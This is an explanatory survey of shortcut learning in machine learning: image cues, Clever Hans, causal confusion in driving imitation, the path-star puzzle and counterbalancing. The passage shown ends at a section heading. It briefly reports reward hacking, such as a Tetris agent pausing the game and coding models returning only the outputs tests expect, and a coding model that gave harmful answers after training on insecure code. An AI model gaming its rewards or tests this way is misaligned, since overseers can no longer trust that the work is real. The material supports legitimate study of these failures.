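# Deciding what to hide from a model in training so that it learns the intended computation

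## How a model can fit its training data by the wrong computation

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, designers collect inputs with the right answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model's outputs match the labels. The algorithm checks only the outputs, so two models can agree on every training example while computing their answers differently, and then give different answers on inputs unlike those in the training set.

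The *intended computation* is the way of getting from input to answer that the designers want the model to learn. A *shortcut* is a different computation that also fits the training data but fails when conditions change, and learning one is called *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and collected cases from across the field. One image classifier recognised cows well on grass but not elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token in the scan, and to guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

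Grass and metal tokens are *cues*, which are pieces of information in training that make a shortcut possible. Designers who know of a cue can remove it, scramble it, show it only to a second model that acts as a teacher, or give it to the original model explicitly.

### Stars and moons

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

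Suppose the training set holds 1,000 pictures, half stars and half moons, and position agrees with shape in every one. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position both make no errors. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source doesn't distinguish them, because both rules pass that test too. If the shapes are instead placed at random, the shape rule scores 100% and the position rule 50%. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a shorter account for general readers by three of the same researchers, argues that both rules are valid solutions to the problem as posed, so there is no reason to expect the network to pick shape. People pick shape because they already expect it to be what matters. Counting white pixels is a third rule that works, since the moons are smaller than the stars, and randomising position would not expose it.

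If position and shape agree in only 95% of the pictures, the position rule makes 50 errors in 1,000 and the shape rule still makes none, so the data now favour shape. Training may still favour position if position is easier to learn.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a way to work out how much easier it has to be. They treat learning as compression. A rule p costs some number of bits to describe, L(p), and then some further bits for each label that it fails to predict with certainty:

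total cost = L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p)

where N is the number of examples. A position rule that is right 95% of the time, and places 95% confidence in each answer, costs about 0.29 bits per label, or 286 bits over 1,000 pictures. A perfect shape rule costs nothing per label. An ideal compressor would therefore choose position whenever the shape rule takes over 286 bits more to describe. With 10,000 pictures the allowance rises to about 2,860 bits, and a shape rule that was too expensive before may now pay for itself. "Describe" has a practical meaning here: Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) from the extra error that a network runs up before it has learned the feature, so a simple rule is one that networks learn quickly.

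Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. Take two solutions, one simple and slightly inaccurate, the other complex and accurate. With n examples, the simple one remains the more probable as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

where Δℓ is its extra loss per example and Δλ is how much lower it scores on a measure of complexity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw the consequence for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want: even data that single out the desired behaviour as the best solution may yield a simpler and worse one. The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, and engineers train networks by gradient descent, a different procedure. The link between the two rests on experiments, among them one in which small networks moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one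 as training went on.

### The evidence that networks prefer easy features

A network "prefers" a feature if training tends to end with the network relying on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks can prefer a less accurate feature because it is easier to extract. They generated data with two hidden features and separately varied each feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it. The more predictive feature matched the label 90% of the time and the less predictive one 85%, but the less predictive one's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. The two features were correlated, so even an optimal classifier would have relied slightly on the less predictive one. The networks relied on it more than that, and deeper networks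 did so more than shallow ones.

Real data is unlikely to have an amplification as high as 64. But in a second experiment, Hermann and colleagues drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square, and a standard image network over-relied on the circle when it covered four times the area of the square, even when the circle predicted the label less well. A photograph of a cow in a large field has a similar imbalance, because the field covers much more of the image than the cow does.

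Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased and concluded that the bias toward shortcut features belongs to nonlinear networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) complicates this conclusion, because shortcut features also dominate the output of trained linear networks in its analysis. It agrees that shortcut features are more available but less predictive, including in real-world data. Researchers also disagree about the origin of the bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts an argument that the bias comes from how networks are parameterised rather than from gradient descent, because networks with random, untrained weights already show it.

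Which feature a network uses depends on the amount of training data as well as on how easy the feature is to learn. Marty and colleagues tested their compression account on handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into those below and those above 5. Each digit had a colour that partly matched the label. With little data the networks went by colour; with more data they switched to the digit's shape. In a second experiment, the pictures also carried a watermark that was hard to learn but identified each picture's source, which improved the network's guesses. Given enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermark, which was another shortcut. Across both experiments, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. These are toy tasks with neatly separate features, but the results count against the hope that a bigger dataset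 will stop models from learning shortcuts.

Designers who guess which easy feature a network relies on may well guess wrong, as the best-known example shows. Standard image networks rely heavily on local shape, but for years researchers believed that they went by texture where people go by shape. The evidence came from experiments with hybrid pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert et al., 2025) objected that the hybrids also spread the texture over the background, which biases the comparison, and instead suppressed one kind of information at a time. Smoothing away texture left a standard network with 80% of its accuracy, but cutting the pictures into small patches and shuffling them, which destroys local shape, left it with only 28%. People kept 76% under the same shuffling. The standard network's architecture kept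 62% when trained with a modern recipe, so how heavily a network relies on local shape depends a good deal on how engineers train it.

Language models show the same weakness. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied the stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, had learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about inventions. If asked when James Watt invented the airplane, for example, it should answer that he did not. But the model had learned to respond to the form of the question, so it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with true inventions mixed in, the false denials became rarer, which is good evidence that the examples caused them. Commercial models made similar errors.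 Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5+8=13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Murray and colleagues found such cases with a tool built to search for them, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter one.

### Cues that correlate and cues that reveal

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the questioner, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was right in 50 of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and Hans stopped tapping when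 they relaxed. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that animal researchers still publish studies open to the same error. Some report that the experimenter gave the animal no feedback, which Beran thinks no experimenter can conclude.

Hans's cue reveals the answer, whereas a star's position only correlates with the label. The questioner's posture changed because the count had reached the answer, but the stars are at the top right only because somebody happened to arrange the pictures that way. A revealing cue comes from someone or something that already has the answer. Perfect agreement in training is not enough to make a cue revealing, since position agrees with the label in all 1,000 pictures of the example above and is still only a correlate.

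The two kinds fail differently. A model that relies on a correlate will give confident wrong answers once the correlation reverses. A model that has learned to read a revealing cue stays right as long as the cue is there, but has no method for finding the answer without it. Answer length is an example of a correlate in language models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that the reward models used to score answers during training often give higher scores to longer ones, even when these are no more helpful. Examples of revealing cues are an answer key left in the prompt and the correct earlier tokens in the path-star task, a graph puzzle in which those tokens give away most of the later ones.

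### Notation and the four choices

We write x for the input without the cue, c for the cue, and y for the label. In the stars and moons example, x is the drawn shape, c is its position, and y is the word "star" or "moon". In the Hans example, x is the question, c is the questioner's posture, and y is the number. This split is an idealisation, because x often contains traces of c. A model is a function, written f(x) if it receives only x and f(x, c) if it also receives the cue.

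| Choice | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | f(x) learns y, with c absent | f(x) |
| Randomising or counterbalancing | c is present but independent of y, so that P(y given c) = P(y) | c may be present |
| Teacher and student | a teacher g(x, c) sees the cue; a student f(x) learns to match the teacher | f(x), without the teacher |
| Supplying the cue openly | f(x, c) learns y with c in plain view | f(x, c₀), with c fixed at one value, or f with c left out |

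In the stars and moons example, designers would withhold the position cue by centring every shape, or randomise it by scattering the shapes. To supply it openly, they would enter the position as a separate input during training, then enter one fixed position for every picture once the model is in use. The teacher's case makes more sense with a different cue, such as a worked solution that helps the teacher explain a problem the student must later solve alone.

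Comparative psychologists have long favoured withholding the cue. Beran, for example, wants experimenters who either don't know the right response or can't see the animal give it. *Avoiding shortcut solutions in artificial intelligence*, from MIT News, describes a machine-learning method by Joshua Robinson and colleagues that removes the simple features a network is using, so that it must find others. Roboticists tend to randomise the colours, textures and lighting of their simulations, and Murray and colleagues used a similar remedy when they mixed in true inventions. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik argued for an informed teacher in his theory of learning using privileged information (LUPI). More recently, some researchers, including some at Anthropic, have advocated supplying the cue openly through inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the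 model shows it less under ordinary prompts.

Some researchers leave the data unchanged and intervene in the model instead. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that weight updates cannot separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it, so it filters the updates. One of its three test cases was a coding model that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. The filter removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the task. Unlike the four choices in the table, this method does not require anyone to name the cue beforehand.

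### Reward hacking and process supervision

Reinforcement learning replaces labels with a reward. The model acts, a program or a judge scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward hacking* is earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Geirhos and colleagues count it as shortcut learning and cite a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing, instead of learning to play. Similarly, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can write code that only returns the outputs those tests expect. The tests are then a revealing cue. Unlike the shortcuts above, a hack can be absent from the data that designers supply, because the model can find it by trial and error.

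*Process supervision* means judging the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. A right answer may rest on a cue, and the steps may show it. This matters more when the reasoning is long. *SWEET* (2026) points out that an error caused by an irrelevant feature at one step can spread through all the later ones and obscure where it began. But whoever judges the steps also sees only some of the information, so the choice of what to hide applies to the judge too.

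Four points are in dispute among people who work on these methods:

- whether a model can rebuild a hidden cue from what remains in x
- how much a teacher should see before its advice stops being of use to a student who sees less
- whether hiding the tests stops a coding model from reward hacking
- what becomes of process supervision when designers hide the prompt or the answer from the model or from its judge

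## Withholding the cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses an imagined example to explain how more information can make a model worse. A neural network is trained to drive on recordings of what a human driver saw and did. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. Once the network controls the car, though, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never brakes. A second network learns from the same recordings with the dashboard masked out. It has to rely on something else, such as a pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

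The masked dashboard is the simplest example of the case for withholding a cue. A model cannot learn to rely on something it never receives. Designers don't have to collect new data or work out how strongly networks prefer the cue. Masking the light also removes nothing useful, because the light only indicates a decision the driver has already made. For the same reasons, some designers hide unit tests from a coding model.

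Researchers call this way of training *imitation learning*, and they use the term *causal confusion* when the network mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. As with the stars and moons, testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The network trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than a network trained without it, but scored worse when it played.

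### Dropping a car's past motion

A real car's recent motion carries much the same information as the symbol on the screen. Drivers mostly go on doing what they did a moment ago, so a network can predict most of their actions by repeating the last one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A network that does this in a stationary car would predict nearly every action correctly but never press the throttle. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found causal confusion in realistic simulated traffic too, in the form of an "inertia problem".

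Many designers therefore drop past motion from the input. De Haan and colleagues reprint an early comparison by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's past positions fitted held-out recordings better, but when driving in the game it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

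Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful comparison in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded city driving, which gives a planner two scores out of 100. The open-loop score compares the planner's intended route with what the human driver did. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds, so its steering affects the situations it faces next.

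| What the planner knows about its own car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.2 | 56.5 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| Position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| The same, with some of these randomly dropped during training | 87.1 | 86.5 |

The planner that was given past motion ranked first on the open-loop test but last when it had to drive. Even the current steering angle was a cue. When Cheng and colleagues changed it from 0.15 to 0.5 radians in a left turn, the planner that was given all the current readings plotted a route off the road.

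The table slightly overstates the benefit of withholding alone, because Cheng and colleagues also trained their planners to recover from examples in which the car had been nudged out of position. Without this practice, the planner that knew only position and heading scored 72, and a planner given past motion scored 66. The practice raised the first score to 86 and barely changed the second. Removing the cue therefore helped somewhat by itself, but helped much more by making the recovery practice effective.

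Withholding motion can also make a planner worse. A car at a given spot should brake differently at 20 kilometres an hour than at 60, and a planner given only the car's position cannot distinguish the two cases. Cheng and colleagues call such a planner "fundamentally ambiguous", and its low open-loop score supports this. *GAD* (2024) reports that a planner without an encoding of its history failed in turning scenes. *LHPF* (2024) adds that a planner given only the present state has no record of what it intended a second ago, so it cannot detect that it has drifted from its plan.

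Some tasks become impossible when the model can't see the history. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. A lemon disappears from view once it is in the bowl, so a robot that sees only the current image cannot know how many it has put in. But giving the robot its whole history brought back the reliance on accidental patterns. The researchers attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations contain very few of them. They therefore withhold most of the history and use a separate vision-language model to pick out a few key frames to keep, such as the moment when the robot pressed a button. On real robots, this gave a success rate 70% higher than the best alternative they tried.

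Random dropping, as in the last row of the table, is another compromise. The network cannot rely on a reading that is often missing, but it still learns how to use it. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) hid past trajectories half the time in training and always at inference. The resulting traffic simulator beat one that was given full histories on every measure.

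These planners all learned by imitation, which affects whether withholding the cue helps. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network with and without the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn as inputs. Under imitation, these readings lowered its closed-loop score slightly, from 54.9 to 53.6, and lowered a transformer's more, from 61.3 to 54.8. When they instead let the network drive in a simulator during training and rewarded it for staying close to the human driver's route, the same readings raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4.

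A likely explanation is that a network that drives during training faces the consequences of copying its past motion, whereas one that only predicts a human's next action does not. Canevaro and colleagues offer a similar account as a hypothesis. *CarPlanner* (2025) also found that randomly hiding past motion helped imitation and harmed reinforcement learning, but it attributes the harm to worse estimates of how well the drive is going, which reinforcement learning relies on. Under either explanation, the driving results support withholding the cue when the training signal does not distinguish the shortcut from the intended computation. Where designers can improve the signal instead, hiding the car's motion may only make the network drive worse.

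### The path-star task

Designers of a driving model can delete the cue from its input, but in a language model the cue can come from the standard training method itself. A language model produces text one *token* (a word, part of a word or, here, a number) at a time. Engineers train it by *teacher-forcing*, in which the model predicts each token while seeing all the correct earlier ones. When the model is in use, it sees its own earlier tokens instead.

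Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small puzzle to show how this can go wrong. Several paths lead out from one central node, like the rays of a star, and never meet again. The model receives a shuffled list of all the edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from start to goal. For example:

- Edges: 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 8→2, 7→3, 5→8
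- Start: 7. Goal: 4
- Answer: 7, 3, 9, 4

The problem is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal, 4. The only edge into 4 comes from 9, the only edge into 9 from 3, and the only edge into 3 from 7, so the path in reverse is 4, 9, 3, 7. A model that has worked this out internally can then write the path forwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan would also accept a model that follows every path outward and picks the one that ends at the goal.

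Teacher-forcing allows something easier still:

| Token to predict | Correct tokens on show | Edges leading out of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7→5 and 7→3 |
| 9 | 7, 3 | 3→9 |
| 4 | 7, 3, 9 | 9→4 |

After the first choice, the model can predict each token just by finding the edge that starts at the node it has just seen and copying the node at the other end, so it can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*. More data doesn't help, because the lookup works on any number of such graphs.

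The lookup can't predict the first node after the start, because two edges lead out of 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the real solution, tracing the path back from the goal, becomes much harder to learn because the other tokens stop contributing. Tracing would predict 9 and 4 as well as 3, so at first the model could learn to trace from its errors on all three. But the lookup is simple and the model learns it quickly. Its errors on 9 and 4 then fall to almost nothing, which leaves gradient descent almost nothing to learn from on those tokens. Only the 3 still provides a signal for learning to trace, and the signal is poor because the model gets the 3 right only if every step of the trace is right.

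### How much one token can teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan put a figure on this difficulty in their Proposition 3. Suppose that the solution is a chain of l steps, and that the learner must fill each step with one subroutine from a set C. A subroutine might be "find the current node in the edge list and output the token two places before it". Suppose also that one wrong subroutine anywhere in the chain spoils the first token completely. Then a learner that gets feedback only on the first token needs time on the order of at least

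|C|^l

With 10 candidate subroutines and 5 steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible programs. A program with four correct steps looks no better than one with none, so the learner can only try programs one after another. If it got feedback on each step separately, it would need at most 10 × 5 = 50 trials. With 10 steps, there would be 10 billion possible programs, but separate feedback would reduce the search to at most 100 trials.

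The proposition depends heavily on its assumptions. Gradient descent doesn't test programs one by one, and a partly correct network might do slightly better than chance, which would give training a signal to follow. The count also treats the choice at each step as independent, but the correct program repeats a single subroutine five times. A learner that could only repeat one subroutine would have just 10 programs to try. A standard transformer isn't restricted in this way, because its layers have separate weights. The proposition is best read as a reason to expect that learning gets harder very fast as the hidden chain gets longer.

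### What Bachmann and Nagarajan found

Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each model 200,000 training graphs with node labels drawn from 0 to 99. Within an experiment, all training and test graphs had the same number of paths and the same path length. Only the labels and the order of the edges changed, so a model could not fail because a test graph was larger or shaped differently. They tested a small transformer and a Mamba model (another architecture), both trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

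The models fitted their training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with d paths their accuracy was only about 1/d, which is 50% for two paths and 20% for five. Picking a path at random and following it to the end would give the same accuracy. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes through the data to see whether the solution would emerge late, but it didn't.

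To check whether the lookup was responsible, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a randomly chosen first node, usually one on the wrong path, and let them continue. The models followed that path to its end nearly 100% of the time, except on graphs with many paths, where they had trouble learning at all. This is good evidence that the models had learned the lookup, but it doesn't by itself show that the lookup stopped them from learning to trace the path. The researchers therefore also changed the training in two ways.

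They first reversed the answers, so the model had to write 4, 9, 3, 7. Even models trained from scratch then learned the task. The reversal didn't withhold the cue, because the model still saw the correct earlier tokens and could still look up a single edge. But in this direction the lookup is the intended computation, since only one edge leads into each node. The result shows that these networks can learn every step of the backward trace if they get feedback on each step.

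The other change, *teacherless* training, did withhold the cue. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases the models could not fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs they fitted it and also solved new puzzles, getting even the first node right. On a graph with five paths, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, as one would expect if it was working back from the goal.

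The teacherless result is evidence both for and against hiding the cue. When the models learned anything, hiding the earlier tokens led them to a real solution that teacher-forcing had never produced. But in most cases the lookup was the only thing these models could learn, so they learned nothing without it.

### Does the cheat have to go?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the diagnosis. Frydenlund argues that a model can learn the path-star task with the lookup still available if training allows *subtask decomposition*, which means that some examples require only part of the full solution, so the model can learn it piece by piece. The original task prevents this by giving the model too much help, which turns most of the answer into practice for an easier task. Frydenlund calls this effect *supervision adulteration*.

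Frydenlund trained small transformers on 100 million freshly generated graphs per run instead of a fixed set of 200,000. He put the question before the graph and used only as many labels as there were nodes. The models still could not learn the standard task, even on graphs of nine nodes. He then tried a series of changes, counting a run as a success if it passed 95% accuracy.

*Masking.* Frydenlund randomly hid or replaced some of the correct earlier tokens. In the example above, suppose the model must predict 9 while the 3 is masked. It can't look up the edge from 3, but it can find 9 by stepping back once from the goal. Predicting the 3 takes two such steps, so the masked example teaches the first half of the full trace. With masking, the models learned the task on small graphs. Teacherless training masks all of the correct earlier tokens, and Frydenlund explains its limited success in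 the same way.

*Edge ordering.* In a standard language model, information can flow only from earlier positions to later ones. When the edges are shuffled, 3→9 may come before or after 9→4, and the model needs a different rule for each case. Frydenlund arranged the edges so that each path's edges appeared in order from the start outward, though still mixed with the edges of other paths. The models could then learn the task, even though they could still see every correct earlier token and the lookup worked as well as before.

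*Ranking the future.* Instead of naming only the next token, the model had to rank all the remaining ones in the order in which they would come, and to rank them above every node on the other paths. At the start of the example, it should put 3 above 9, 9 above 4, and 4 above 5, 8 and 2. For each pair in which node j should outrank node k, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (score of j − score of k))

so it disappears once j leads by at least 1. The lookup cannot rank 9 and 4 at this point, because the model hasn't yet seen the nodes that lead to them. Ranking did better than two simpler ways of predicting several future tokens. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested a similar objective, and it was the only one of those tried to solve graphs with five paths of length five.

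Frydenlund also had successes with naming a random node on the path as the goal, and with mixing graphs of different sizes. Both methods leave the lookup intact and include shorter problems in the training data.

Frydenlund tested graphs with two to five paths of 5 to 15 nodes, and each of these methods began to fail somewhere in that range as he added paths or made them longer. He concedes that this is the main limitation of the work, but argues that small graphs are enough to refute a claim that the task is unlearnable.

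They are enough for that, though the rest of his case is less secure. Masking and ranking both weaken the lookup and create subtasks, so their success fits either account. The random goals and mixed sizes are better evidence, because they leave the lookup intact and the models learn anyway. Edge ordering also leaves the lookup intact, but it is hard to see what subtask it creates, and Frydenlund says he doesn't know exactly how the models overcame the left-to-right constraint. He also leaves open whether a shortcut, once learned, does active harm.

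Neither account fully explains the original failure. When Frydenlund repeated the random-goal experiment with Bachmann and Nagarajan's settings (a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the graph before the question), only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) likewise attributes differences between published results to whether researchers generate new graphs for every batch or reuse the same 200,000.

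Another of Frydenlund's experiments casts doubt on whether the task tests planning. He had models begin by listing the first node of every path with that path's end node. They could identify and sort both sets of nodes but failed to match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching a first node to its end node involves no choice between paths. Frydenlund concludes that the models' difficulty is in reconstructing a path from scattered edges, and he advises against using the puzzle to compare planning methods.

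### The dispute in 2026

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) went further than Frydenlund and trained ordinary left-to-right transformers to near-perfect accuracy on the original task, without changing the edge order or the answers. They generated new graphs throughout training, up to 50 million per run, and trained the models to predict the description of the graph as well as the path. Models trained to predict only the path learned slowly or stalled.

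The course of training is more informative than the final score. Accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues attribute the first jump to learning single-edge steps, and the second to learning to look all the way to the goal. If they are right, the models learned the lookup first and then the real solution, perhaps by building on the lookup, so the cheat delayed learning but didn't prevent it. The delay is still a problem, because the number of examples needed grew rapidly with the size of the graph.

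It grew much more slowly for *diffusion* language models, which start with the answer blanked out and can fill in the tokens in any order. Those in the experiment filled in the path from the goal back to the start. Trainin and colleagues call this a shortcut because the models never learned to look ahead, but Bachmann and Nagarajan describe tracing back from the goal as a proper solution. Whether it counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers wanted. Not every diffusion model finds the backward route. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models solved graphs with five paths while left-to-right models stayed near 20%, but some training runs produced diffusion models that guessed forwards instead.

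In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the cheat from other obstacles to learning. On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, standard training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict the next two tokens at every position raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. They then replaced the star with a binary tree, in which every node along the way has two edges leading out. A single lookup now leaves two equally likely next nodes at each step, so the cheat no longer works. Standard training began to improve with more data, which suggests that the cheat had been holding it back. Predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, so the cheat was not the only obstacle.

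The tree doesn't settle the argument with Frydenlund, because it both removes the cheat and adds subtasks. At each later node, the model has to choose a branch again, with fewer steps left to the goal, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Standard training should therefore improve under either account.

Huang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. In the smallest star, where each path has three nodes, the token after next is the goal, which is already given in the question. Training the network to predict this token teaches its first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the edge that leads there. They proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer and saw similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer.

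Designers can get a similar benefit by adding to the training data. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a later stretch of the path and inserted it between two special markers before the first choice. In the example, the model would have to write 9 before 3. They kept teacher-forcing and hid nothing. On graphs with five paths of length five, accuracy rose from 20% to 100%, even when the trained model wrote the path without the inserted part. On graphs with two paths of length ten, accuracy was still about 50% when the model wrote the path directly, but the best version reached 91% when it first wrote a subgoal of its own. Bachmann has also moved toward supplying more feedback. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, have the network run several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token, and score those steps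 against the real future tokens. Their method beat standard training on mazes and Sudoku.

### When removal leaves enough to learn from

The first requirement is that the remaining input should still determine the answer. With x for the remaining input, c for the cue and y for the answer, as before, removal loses no information if

P(y given x, c) = P(y given x)

for every x and c that can occur. The brake light passes this test if the view of the road already shows whether to brake. A car's speed fails it, and so does the number of lemons in the bowl. When a cue fails, designers can keep the part that the task needs, as Sobol Mark and colleagues do with their key frames, or drop the cue only some of the time.

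Deleting the cue also doesn't help if the model can reconstruct it from other inputs. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that imitators commonly recover past actions from past images. Designers also have to know which input is the cue, and de Haan and colleagues propose a search to find it. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible masks (choices of which inputs to hide), or 1,024 for ten inputs, so they train a single network under randomly chosen masks to act under any of them. They then find the best mask by measuring the network's reward when it acts, or by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between masks.

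Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, train a second network to mask as much of the input as it can while keeping the task solvable. They tested this on a simulated running robot with distracting video in the background. With expert demonstrations and mild distraction, the robot's average return rose from 43 to 176, but with weaker demonstrations and heavy distraction it fell from 11 to 3. The method can also keep the wrong cue, because it favors whatever solves the task using the least input. A brake light covers a very small patch of the image and predicts braking perfectly in the recordings, so the second network might well keep the light and mask the road.

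The path-star task shows that training must not only meet the information requirement but also give the model feedback it can learn from. The graph, the start and the goal fix the whole path, so an ideal learner could work it out without seeing the correct earlier tokens. Yet most of the teacherless models learned nothing useful.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far a model can get without such feedback. They asked for only the first node, so there were no later tokens to look up and the cheat was impossible. They trained each model on paths of a single length, so it had no shorter problems to learn from. A small transformer learned to trace paths of up to three steps but failed at four, and adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both much larger, reached five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could prompt with examples but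 not fine-tune, reached seven. Accuracy fell from near-perfect to chance when paths grew by about one step, roughly as one would expect from Proposition 3.

The models had more trouble learning the method than carrying it out. Models trained on five-step paths could solve some paths of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of short and long problems. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward trace before answering, the models learned to solve paths of 20 steps within 20 training updates.

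These results favour Frydenlund's account of what a model needs to learn the task, since removing the cheat entirely did not make longer paths learnable. They don't show that the cheat is harmless, because no model in the experiment had access to it. Hiding the cue can be enough when only a few unsupervised steps lie between the remaining input and the answer, as when a driver sees a pedestrian and brakes. If there are many steps, the designer also has to provide shorter problems or feedback on the steps in between.

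## Randomising and counterbalancing the cue

Designers cannot withhold every cue. Answer options have to be listed in some order, and a grader that compares two responses has to read one of them first. But designers can make the order useless as a guide to the answer. If the correct option appears equally often in every position, then P(y given c) = P(y), and a model gains nothing by favouring one position. The model also practises answering with the cue present, which helps if the cue will still be there when people use the model.

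### Four items, twenty-four orders

Experimental psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Suppose volunteers taste and rate four soups. They may rate the first one generously because they are hungry, so if everyone starts with the same soup, nobody can tell whether its high rating comes from the soup or the hunger. *Full counterbalancing* uses every possible order equally often. This is manageable for four soups, which have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, but not for twelve, which have 479,001,600.

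A *Latin square* needs only as many orders as there are items, because it puts each item in each position once:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Order 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Order 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Order 4 | D | A | B | C |

Suppose coming first adds a point to a soup's rating. If each soup comes first in one order out of four, every soup's average rises by a quarter of a point and the ranking stays the same.

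This square does not balance which soup follows which. B comes straight after A in three of the four orders and never straight after C or D. If A is so spicy that it dulls the tongue, only B is tasted with a dulled tongue. Psychologists call this a *carry-over effect*. With a better choice of four orders (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB), each soup comes straight after each of the others exactly once. Even then, the experimenter has to assume that the dulling lasts for only one soup and that coming first helps every soup equally.

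### Swapping the order for a model

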